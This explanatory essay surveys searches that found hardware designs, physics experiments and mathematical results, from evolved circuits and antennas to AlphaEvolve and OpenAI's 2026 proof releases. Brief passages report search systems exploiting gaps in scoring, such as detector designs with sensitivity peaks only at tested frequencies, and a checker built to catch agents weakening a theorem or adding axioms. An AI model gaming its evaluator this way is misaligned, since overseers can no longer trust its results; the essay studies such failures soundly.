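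In the 1997 paper, Thompson moved his evolved circuit to a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back, its best circuit lost some of its score, while another member worked perfectly. Retellings of the experiment often add that the circuit failed on any other chip, but this test used a single chip.

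Temperature had a similar effect. The chip was at about 31 ± 5 °C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. The output flickered for one of the tones when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and for the other at 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening. The circuit did generalise to tones not used in the search, giving a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kHz.

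Thompson had scored every candidate on one patch of silicon and over one range of temperatures, so the winning circuit was narrowly fitted to those conditions. To remedy this, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He later reported that evolving on several chips under varied conditions could produce a more robust circuit.

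### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kg. According to Linden, Hornby and colleagues, its antennas had to weigh less than 165 g and fit into a cylinder 15.24 cm in height and diameter. The signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions, at all angles between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis and in every compass direction. The antenna also had to meet strict limits on how much power it reflected back into the electronics at the two frequencies it used.

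Each candidate was a small program whose instructions either added a piece of wire of a given length or changed the direction of the next piece. The search built one arm this way, made three rotated copies, and used an electromagnetic simulator to calculate the antenna's performance. The score multiplied penalties for reflected power, weak gain and directions in which the gain fell below the minimum. According to SpaceNews, the first design took about ten hours of computing time.

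While the first antenna was going through flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The new antenna also needed some signal strength within 40° of its axis. Four identical arms cancel one another's signal exactly along the axis, so the old design could not be adjusted to meet this requirement. The team switched to a single unbranched arm, changed the scoring, and had a new prototype within a month. They chose an unbranched arm partly because the workshop had struggled to make branching antennas precisely enough.

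The evolved antenna looks like a randomly bent paperclip. Its designers described it as organic-looking and thought an expert would probably not have produced it. Measurements in a radio test chamber confirmed that it met the requirements, and it went into space on 22 March 2006. Linden and colleagues call it the first computer-evolved hardware to do so.

They also compared the evolved antenna with a conventional one, made of four helical wires, that a contractor had designed for the same mission. Each satellite carried two antennas, so the team measured pairs on a mock-up. Two conventional antennas reached an efficiency of 38%, a mixed pair reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months of work, and the conventional one took five. These results are strong evidence that the evolved antenna was good, but weaker evidence that people couldn't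 have matched it, because the comparison covers only one design by one contractor.

Nobody could easily say what any particular bend in the antenna was for, but the physical laws governing it were well known, and the simulator predicted its behaviour well enough for engineers to rely on it. The finished antenna was also extremely specialised, as a change of orbit had made its predecessor useless. The engineers could reuse the search software and their knowledge of which class of antenna to try next.

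### MELVIN and its successors

Quantum-optics experiments send photons through an arrangement of crystals, beam splitters, holograms and other parts. Physicists often want the photons to come out *entangled*, meaning that they share a single quantum state, so that measurements on them are correlated in ways that separate states cannot explain. It is hard to guess which arrangement will produce which state. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes a program called MELVIN that assembles parts at random and calculates the resulting state with symbolic algebra. If the state meets the user's criteria, the program keeps the arrangement and then removes unnecessary parts.

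In one run, MELVIN searched among about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements for roughly 150 hours on a notebook computer. It found 51 experiments, each for a different kind of entanglement. One was the first workable design for a three-photon state that physicists had known only in its simpler, two-level form.

Krenn and colleagues explained several of the designs' odd features in the same paper. In 50 of the 51 designs, one of the four paths leading out of the crystals never mixed with any other path. Sometimes both pairs of photons come from the same crystal, which spoils the experiment. With one path unmixed, these events never trigger all four detectors, so they drop out of the data. Some designs also used a beam splitter just to discard half the light, because the toolbox contained no ordinary filters.

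MELVIN could also store a successful arrangement and use it as a single part later. In a second search, for devices that move photons through a fixed cycle of states, it ran for 250 hours without stored parts and found no device for cycles of three or eight states. With stored parts, it found a three-state device in 90 minutes on average and an eight-state one in about three and a half hours. Building on earlier candidates helped far more here than a moderately longer search would have.

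In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Krenn describes a surprising result from 2014. He gave his search program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. Loosely speaking, the photons in a pair could both be red, both green or both blue. Two such pairs have 3 × 3 = 9 joint possibilities, so he thought nine dimensions was the limit. A week later, the program had found a state entangled in ten dimensions.

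Krenn needed several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to understand how the design worked. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, and these two possibilities were in quantum superposition. Which crystal the photons came from therefore became an extra property that could be entangled. Leonard Mandel's group had used the same trick in a famous 1991 experiment, which Krenn had not known about.

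By the standards of novelty set out earlier, the trick was new to the searcher but already published, though its use for creating complex entanglement was new. Once the physicists understood the trick, they could apply it to many other cases by hand. In 2017 they published a paper on the idea, which Krenn says none of them had invented. They then noticed that the number of ways to combine two, three and four photon sources matched a known sequence in graph theory. This led them to describe experiments as graphs, and several groups have since tested predictions based on that description. This is a clear counterexample to the view that such finds stay opaque and narrow, though it took years of human work to understand and extend the trick.

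People have built many of these designs in the laboratory, and *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) lists several. It also argues that searches over discrete parts tend to give results that scientists can interpret. A later program, PyTheus, adjusts the weights in a graph that represents all possible experiments of a given size. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) reports 100 designs found this way.

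One PyTheus design performs entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never interacted. It looked nothing like the standard method, which Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed in 1993. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* quotes Krenn as saying he was "convinced that it must be wrong". His team's mathematical analysis showed that the design should work and was simpler than the standard one. In December 2024, a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built it and that it worked.

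All these searches return one experiment at a time. To get the same kind of state with more photons, one has to search again, and the search space grows quickly. In 2024, Sören Arlt, Krenn and colleagues tried searching instead for a program that generates the whole family. It is easy to write a random program and compute which states its experiments produce, but hard to find the program from the states. They therefore generated many pairs of programs and states, and trained a language model to predict the program from the first few states. The model writes readable Python code that takes a number as input and constructs an experiment of that size.

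Running a program like this on larger cases than those in the prompt provides a held-out test. Most families are harder to solve, but Arlt and colleagues found previously unknown general constructions, including some for states studied in condensed-matter physics. Readers can see from the loop in such a program what changes as the experiment grows. Searching for programs instead of single designs therefore made the results easier to transfer to larger cases and easier to read.

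### Gravitational-wave detectors

Krenn later applied the approach to much larger machines. The LIGO detectors measure gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space, by comparing laser light from two 4 km arms set at right angles. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for different arrangements of the lasers, mirrors and beam splitters.

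The researchers started from a grid of optical parts that could represent a very large number of arrangements. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so they could search across layouts by adjusting up to a few hundred continuous numbers with gradient methods. Their program, Urania, ran 1,000 of these optimisations in parallel and simplified designs by deleting parts that made no difference. The whole project used about 1.5 million CPU-hours, mostly to simulate detectors.

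For a fair comparison, the researchers optimised more than 50 settings of LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, for each range of frequencies. More than 50 of Urania's designs still outperformed it. For signals from the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, the best design was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector's range is proportional to its sensitivity, and the volume of space it covers grows as the cube of its range, so this could multiply the number of detections by almost 70.

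Designs could also score well because of gaps in the simulation and scoring. Krenn and colleagues scored each design at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, Urania produced designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly the tested frequencies. They also found that their simplified designs with short cavities had unacceptable thermal noise, which the main score had left out, so they had to optimise them again with a minimum length of 5 m instead of 10 cm.

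Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first designs were "really not comprehensible by people" and that it took months to understand what the program had done. The team was able to explain much of how the designs work. Most of those it examined send laser light into the far sides of the arms, whereas LIGO sends it in through a central beam splitter. The team found that this gives the same response as LIGO's layout but can use weaker lasers. In the all-purpose design, a 3 km cavity near the output reduces quantum noise in a way that closely resembles a theoretical proposal from about two decades earlier. The design for supernova signals contains 10-gram mirrors that move under the pressure of the light, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise.

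The team presented only three designs in detail, and simplified them by hand before explaining them. They found the neutron-star design the least intuitive, and its simplified version is half as sensitive as the original. Their explanation therefore covers a weaker design, and there is no equally clear explanation yet for why the original is twice as sensitive.

Nobody has built any of these detectors, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*. Some beam splitters would have to be accurate to about 0.1%, and the group still wants to include more sources of noise, which could change which designs perform best. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 or 15% more sensitive if the ideas had been available when it was being built. That practical benefit is much smaller than the headline figures, but still large for such a machine.

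Later searches address some of these limits. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) replaces the slow simulator with a neural network. This is difficult because changing one setting can alter a design's quality by several orders of magnitude. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) adds reinforcement learning so that the search can handle choices that have no gradient, such as materials.

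### Wireless chips

The claim that people cannot understand a found design rarely comes from the designers as plainly as it did in the case of some wireless chips. In 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues, in a project led from Princeton University, published a method in *Nature Communications* for designing the metal structures that guide and radiate high-frequency signals on a chip. Engineers usually start from a few regular templates, such as coils and straight lines, and tune their dimensions. (Machine learning for chip layout is a different task, since it arranges blocks that already exist.)

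The Princeton-led team divided the area into small squares, each either metal or empty. They trained a neural network to predict how any such pattern would affect a signal. Each prediction takes far less time than a full electromagnetic simulation, so a search could try a great many patterns and return a design within minutes. The designs look like random blots.

These designs work in silicon. In 2022, Sengupta's group reported measurements of an amplifier with metal structures designed by deep learning. Its maximum output power stayed within 3 decibels of the peak, or above about half of it, from 30 to 94 GHz, an unusually wide band for one amplifier. The 2024 paper extended the method to structures with many connections and to antennas, and combined them with complete circuits.

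In Princeton's announcement of the work, Sengupta said of the structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He also said that the method has pitfalls that human designers still need to correct. The first remark is an expert's impression, which the team did not test by, for example, asking engineers to predict the effect of changing part of a pattern. As with the ST5 antenna, anyone with a simulator can calculate the fields in such a structure very accurately, but engineers lack a short explanation of why one pattern works better than another. The gravitational-wave designs seemed similarly impossible to understand until several physicists spent months studying them, and few people would spend that long on one component of an amplifier.

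### What case reports can prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. Thompson's circuit shows that a search can find a working design that depends on effects nobody put in the specification, and the entanglement-swapping experiment shows that it can find a simpler method than the one specialists had used for three decades.

The cases also show that both small and large searches can produce designs that surprise specialists. Thompson's search ran on one desktop computer and MELVIN's on a notebook computer, while the detector search used thousands of times as much computing. The cases don't show how more or less computing would have changed each search's results, because nobody repeated these searches at several sizes.

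These case reports don't show how often searches produce surprising results. Dharna and colleagues describe their 26 anecdotes as curated, and they collected them because they were surprising. Researchers also have little reason to write up a search that returned a standard antenna, and even less if it returned nothing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 searches produce something striking. If researchers publish nine of those results and 5% of the rest, about 59 reports will appear, and 15% of them will be striking, although the true share is 1%. A collection of anecdotes adds to this bias because it includes only the striking results.

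Some failures do get published, usually as a remark in a report of a success. Thompson mentions his failed scoring rule, and the MELVIN paper reports 250-hour runs that found nothing. The ST5 team performed "numerous runs" and built the best antenna, but did not say how many runs there were. That is a reasonable way to make an antenna, but without the number of runs, readers cannot estimate how often such a search succeeds.

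The same selection probably makes found designs seem harder to understand than they are. A strange design that baffles its makers is a better story than one any engineer could follow, and the explanation tends to come later and get less attention. There may also be a bias in the other direction, since a design that nobody understands may never be published, especially if a journal asks for an explanation. Nobody knows which effect is larger. To find out, researchers would have to list their searches before running them and then report every result.

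## Machine-checked results in mathematics and algorithms

In mathematics, a short program can often confirm a result exactly, however strange the search that produced it, whereas readers of a hardware case report have to rely on its makers' simulators, measurements and impressions. Such a check settles whether a reported search succeeded, but failed searches still go unreported.

A computer can confirm by calculation that a finite object, such as a table of coefficients, has a certain property. It can also check a general proof line by line if the proof is in a formal language. Experts have to check proofs written in ordinary prose, and by late 2026 language models were producing such proofs much faster than experts could read them.

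### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, two for each of the four entries in the answer. In 1969, the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. If the first matrix has entries a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁ and a₂₂, and the second has entries b₁₁ to b₂₂, his seven products are:

- M₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- M₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
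- M₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- M₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- M₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- M₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- M₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The answer then needs only additions and subtractions: c₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇, c₁₂ = M₃ + M₅, c₂₁ = M₂ + M₄, and c₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆. For example, M₃ + M₅ expands to a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the correct value of c₁₂.

In all seven products, the factor from the first matrix stays on the left. The scheme therefore still works when the entries are matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. To multiply two 4×4 matrices, one can cut each into four 2×2 blocks and treat the blocks as entries. This takes seven products of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64.

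Any scheme of this type is a list of products. Each product multiplies some combination of a's by some combination of b's and adds the result, with suitable coefficients, to entries of the answer. For 4×4 matrices, that makes three lists of 16 coefficients per product: u, v and w. A scheme with R products is correct exactly when

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R,

where u⊗v⊗w is the 16×16×16 table of all products of one entry from each list, and T is a fixed table of zeros and ones that records which products of entries belong where in the answer. A computer can check these 4,096 equations in a moment. Finding a short list is much harder. Even for 3×3 matrices, nobody knows the smallest possible number of products, and the best known is 23.

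In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the problem as a game for one player. The player starts from T, subtracts a term u⊗v⊗w at each move, and tries to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. In arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, the 4×4 game offers about 280 trillion choices at every move. A neural network proposed moves, and a tree search explored what could follow the promising ones. The network was trained on its own games and on artificial puzzles with known solutions, made by adding up random terms of the form u⊗v⊗w. AlphaTensor won the 4×4 game modulo 2 in 47 moves. The resulting scheme fails for ordinary numbers because pairs of terms that must cancel add up to 2 instead.

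AlphaEvolve searched for a program that could find matrix multiplication schemes. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard gradient method, which adjusts the coefficients until the two sides of the equation nearly agree. The evaluator ran each rewritten program from many random starting points and recorded the smallest number of products the program reached and how often it reached that number. Since gradient methods produce values like 0.4998, the evaluator rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number, so that a successful scheme was exact. After 15 mutations, the program produced a scheme for 4×4 matrices with 48 products and complex coefficients.

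Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices as the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in 56 years. Shmuel Winograd had already published a method that takes 48 multiplications in the 1960s, but it works only if ab = ba for the matrix entries. It therefore fails when the entries are themselves matrices, so unlike AlphaEvolve's scheme, it can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

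A month later, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic turned AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with only rational coefficients. The complex coefficients had seemed a serious limitation, since multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications. They removed them with a change of coordinates. Any valid scheme can be turned into another by replacing A with PAQ⁻¹ and B with QBR⁻¹, multiplying those, and undoing P and R⁻¹ on the result. The restriction to complex numbers therefore came only from the particular version of the scheme that the search had found.

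| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | Everywhere |
| Strassen's scheme applied twice (1969) | 49 | Everywhere |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve (May 2025) | 48 | Complex arithmetic |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (June 2025) | 48 | Any arithmetic that allows division by 2 |

Reducing the multiplications from 49 to 48 saves 2%, but the saving compounds at each level of blocks. Matrices with about a million rows need ten levels, so they take 19% fewer multiplications, though extra additions and data movement can cancel the gain.

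Neither the 47-multiplication scheme nor the 48-multiplication scheme has a short explanation so far. Schemes of this kind can be hard to explain even when a person finds them. Strassen's had no obvious explanation when he published it. Mathematicians have since explained it in several ways, and in 2017 Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore derived it from the symmetry of an equilateral triangle.

### Random walks that beat AlphaTensor

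AlphaTensor also found a way to multiply 5×5 matrices modulo 2 with 96 products, two fewer than the previous record. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published a method that needs 95, which they found by transforming AlphaTensor's scheme until one product became unnecessary.

They then turned the idea into a general method. Suppose two products in a scheme share a factor u. Then

u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w).

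Replacing the left side with the right side is called a flip. It leaves the scheme correct and the number of products unchanged. After many random flips, two products may share two factors and can then merge into one, because u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v⊗w′ = u⊗v⊗(w + w′). The flip graph has a point for every correct scheme and a link for every flip. The search is a random walk on this graph that moves to a scheme with one fewer product whenever two products can merge.

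A flip-graph walk can start from the usual method of multiplication. It needs no neural network, and every scheme it visits is already correct, whereas AlphaTensor had to search for a correct one. Flip-graph walks reached 47 products for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 and set new records for 5×5 matrices in ordinary arithmetic. In 2025, Moosbauer and Michael Poole restricted the walk to schemes with certain symmetries and reduced the number of products to 93 for 5×5 matrices and 153 for 6×6 matrices. AlphaEvolve matched the 93 but didn't improve on it.

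A search that used less computation, over a better-chosen space, matched some of AlphaTensor's results and beat others. The large amount of computation used to train AlphaTensor therefore doesn't show that finding them required that much. However, this search came later, and its first success started from AlphaTensor's scheme.

### Cap sets, and what people learned from the program

FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that contains no line. Three different strings form a line if their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. For strings of eight digits, the largest known cap set had 496 strings until FunSearch found one with 512.

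The search evolved a short function that gives each of the 6,561 possible strings a priority. Fixed code then went through the strings in order of priority and added each one that did not complete a line with strings already chosen, which produced the set of 512. The result is easy to check because any two strings determine the third on their line, so a computer only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, that the third string is not in it.

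At the success rate that Peran and colleagues report, 4 in 140 runs, an even chance of finding a cap set of size 512 takes 24 runs. Novikov and colleagues say that FunSearch used millions of samples from its language model, compared with thousands for AlphaEvolve. The cap set is therefore a reasonable example of a result that depended on a large search, at least with the language models of 2023.

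The mathematicians learned most from a related search for *admissible sets*, which are collections of strings that can be used to build cap sets in arbitrarily high dimensions. When they read one of the programs the search had found, they noticed that it treated the digits in groups of three, and that rotating the digits within any group left the whole collection unchanged. They then searched only for collections with this symmetry, which they had not specified in advance, and this made much larger cases manageable. The results raised the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow from a factor of 2.2180 per dimension to 2.2202. The upper bound is about 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

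### Objects that suggest no reason

Readers can learn much less from a result on the MAX-4-CUT problem that AlphaEvolve produced in 2025. The problem is to colour the points of a network with four colours so that the links between points of different colours have the greatest total weight. Finding the best colouring is hard, so theorists study how close to it a fast algorithm can be guaranteed to get. To prove a limit, they take a problem already known to be hard to approximate and replace each of its conditions with a small weighted network called a gadget. Colourings of the gadget must score higher when the condition holds than when it doesn't, and a bigger difference gives a stronger limit.

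Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to look for gadgets. For MAX-4-CUT, it found one with 19 variables, in which some links weigh up to 1,429 times as much as others. The gadget implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 0.987 of the best possible value, unless P = NP. The previous limit was 0.9883.

Four colours and 19 variables give about 275 billion colourings to check, or somewhat fewer allowing for symmetry. AlphaEvolve also rewrote the checking program to run up to 10,000 times faster. Since the faster checker might contain a new mistake, the researchers confirmed the final gadget with the original brute-force version. The gadget is therefore correct beyond reasonable doubt, but nothing about it suggests why it needs 19 variables or why its weights differ so much.

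The gadget is a single object that is hard to explain, but the theorem proved with it applies to every network, because the proof reuses the gadget as often as necessary. On the related problem with three colours, AlphaEvolve's gadget gave a limit of 0.9649, weaker than the 16/17 (about 0.941) that people had proved with an argument designed for that problem.

Searching for programs instead of objects may not produce a readable rule. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that fill a grid with as many ones as possible without putting ones at all nine crossings of any three rows and three columns. For an 11 × 21 grid, the search reached 116 ones. Other mathematicians had already proved that more is impossible, so 116 is the maximum. The search also settled two other sizes, at a cost of $15 to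 $30 each.

Seven of the programs reached the proven maximum. Two of those do little more than print a finished grid, two build the grid from cyclic shifts of a pattern, and three repeatedly remove some ones and put others back in a fixed order. Bhan and colleagues suggest that this last approach might work for other sizes, but they haven't tested it as a general method. They also report lower bounds for 41 further sizes, and some of these bounds are probably below the true maximum. The search found the correct answer for only four of the seven sizes where it was already known.

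### From one size to every size

Novikov and colleagues first tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and report that it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. In late 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tested it on 67 problems, and again it usually matched the best known result and sometimes beat it. Most of these results apply to only one size of the problem.

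Georgiev and his co-authors also tried requiring a single program to handle many sizes, and the evaluator scored it on all of them. This was harder, but in some cases the program amounted to a formula that people could then try to prove.

Their clearest success concerns *Kakeya sets* over finite fields. In three dimensions, these are sets of points in a p × p × p grid that contain a complete line in every direction, where p is a prime number and all arithmetic is modulo p. The aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points that works whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, it uses 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think, another Google system, proved that the construction works for all such p, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned this into a formal proof that a computer could check. The result covers infinitely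 many grids but improves only slightly on earlier work, since the main term p³/4 was already known.

For the closely related *Nikodym sets*, Tao later published a new construction with a proof written entirely by people, and credited AlphaEvolve and Deep Think with inspiring the initial ideas. AlphaEvolve did less well in number theory. When the researchers asked it for good elementary approximations to the prime number theorem, it made little use of the problem's structure, even with hints from experts. Tao has suggested that the prompts may have been the cause, or that such problems don't suit this kind of search.

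People can sometimes generalise a find that the system left as a single object. One of the original AlphaEvolve problems is to find how large the set of differences between two sets of whole numbers can be while the set of their sums stays small, as measured by an exponent. AlphaEvolve raised the best known exponent from 1.1446 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. Later that month, Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.1730, a slightly larger gain, with a set that has more than 10⁴³⁵⁴⁶ elements. No computer could store that set, but Gerbicz could describe it and calculate the sizes he needed. A search can reach examples of that size only if its candidates are descriptions and its evaluator can calculate scores from them.

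### A 200-terabyte proof, and whether anyone understands it

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek published a result whose proof, unlike a matrix scheme or a cap set, is too large to print. They asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), is all one colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825.

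The positive half is easy to check, since one list of 7,824 colours is enough to prove it. Proving the negative half requires ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings. The researchers' software split the problem into about a million cases and ran a SAT solver, a program for true-or-false problems like 3-SAT, on each one. The solver recorded its proof that each case had no solution. The calculation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a complete proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a separate program checked. In 2017, another team confirmed the result using a checker that they had proved correct in Coq, a system for writing formal proofs.

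The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko had described the difficulty with such proofs in 1979, writing about the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976, using a computer to check well over a thousand configurations. Tymoczko argued that a mathematical proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can go through it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody could do that with the computer's part. He compared accepting it to an imaginary community accepting any theorem announced by Simon, a brilliant mathematician, only because Simon has always been right. In his view, mathematicians who accept the four-colour theorem know it partly by experiment, as physicists know their results.

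His critics accepted that the proof was unusual but disputed the conclusions he drew from it. Paul Teller replied that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. What people can survey also changes as their tools improve. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs often contain calculations, and that trusting one's own arithmetic on paper is already a way of relying on experience. Edward Swart added that long case-by-case checks by hand are at least as likely to contain mistakes as computer checks.

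These replies give good support to the claim that people can know such a theorem is true. Formal checking has since strengthened that support, because people now have to trust only a small program that many others have examined. It does much less to help them understand the theorem. Someone who accepts the whole 200-terabyte proof still has no idea why the colouring fails at 7,825 instead of at 5,000 or 20,000.

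The statement about Pythagorean triples may have no short proof. In any standard formal system that includes arithmetic, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof, so some short theorems have only enormous proofs. Nobody has shown that this is one of them, and someone could still find a short, illuminating proof.

### OpenAI's releases of 2026

Language models now write proofs, and Lean, a system similar to Coq, has become the usual way to check them. A person or a model states a theorem and writes a proof in Lean's language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows. Authors can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", which makes gaps easy to count.

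OpenAI's releases range from fully checked to entirely unchecked. In August 2026, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean proofs containing no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof.

The next release, on 6 October, was much larger. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, and the others had only prose arguments, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores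 y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Errors led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts less than 24 hours after release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and it later corrected others whose mistakes had invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the proofs to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the proofs that lacked a Lean version. These early withdrawals don't give an error rate, because experts had read only a small part of the collection by then.

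Some of the biggest claims in the manuscripts still needed outside confirmation. One was that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture, would put the limit at 1/2. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person would get "an instant Fields Medal" for this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the collection, but according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group had not endorsed the findings.

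This release is more informative than most of the hardware reports because it gives the number of problems attempted. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to also publish the list of problems the model failed to solve. Without that list, readers cannot tell which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on.

Opinions on readability varied. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts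 warn against sharing research* reports a more general worry that mathematicians won't be able to build on results if they can't tell how the model reached them.

A badly written proof can still be understandable. In *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, Bañuelos (2026) describes how the model GPT-6 Astra proved a conjecture on 27 September, and how Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, spent ten days with a colleague working out the proof and rewriting it. OpenAI published its own proof of the conjecture a few hours before they posted theirs, but Kogler considers his and his colleague's version much better. This is only one case, and Kogler is judging his own work, but it suggests that some of these proofs become clear after days of expert effort.

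It is unclear whether anyone will make that effort hundreds of times. Tao compared learning that a problem has a solution to hearing the ending of a film, because people explore the problem less richly afterwards. More than twenty Fields Medalists signed an open letter warning against solutions cut off from human understanding. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics went further, urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Michael Douglas of Harvard, by contrast, saw the release as the start of a new era.

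A paper can remain in doubt even when it comes with a Lean proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean code does not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a correct solution. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs, in which case the computer has not checked the one that people can read.

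On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The third is a claimed 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical theory. This claim remains unchecked because OpenAI has kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

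### Quantum programs that nobody can test

For some algorithms, such as large quantum programs, a formal proof is the only way to score a candidate. Today's quantum computers are too small to run these programs, and ordinary computers can't simulate them. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used Lean as the evaluator. For each problem, the Google researchers wrote a Lean file stating what the program must do and how to count its cost. The file had gaps for the program, its cost and the proofs that both were right. Teams of agents based on Gemini 4, a Google language model, filled in the gaps and exchanged ideas. A separate checker then compared each submission with the original file, in case an agent had weakened the theorem or added an axiom to make the proof easier.

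The goal in most of the problems was to minimize the number of qubits (the quantum version of bits) multiplied by the number of T gates, an operation that takes a lot of resources on error-corrected quantum computers. One problem was to simulate an alpha particle moving through hydrogen fuel in a fusion reactor, with 218 electrons and 216 protons. The agents' program has a product 11.8 times lower than the baseline's and needs 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650.

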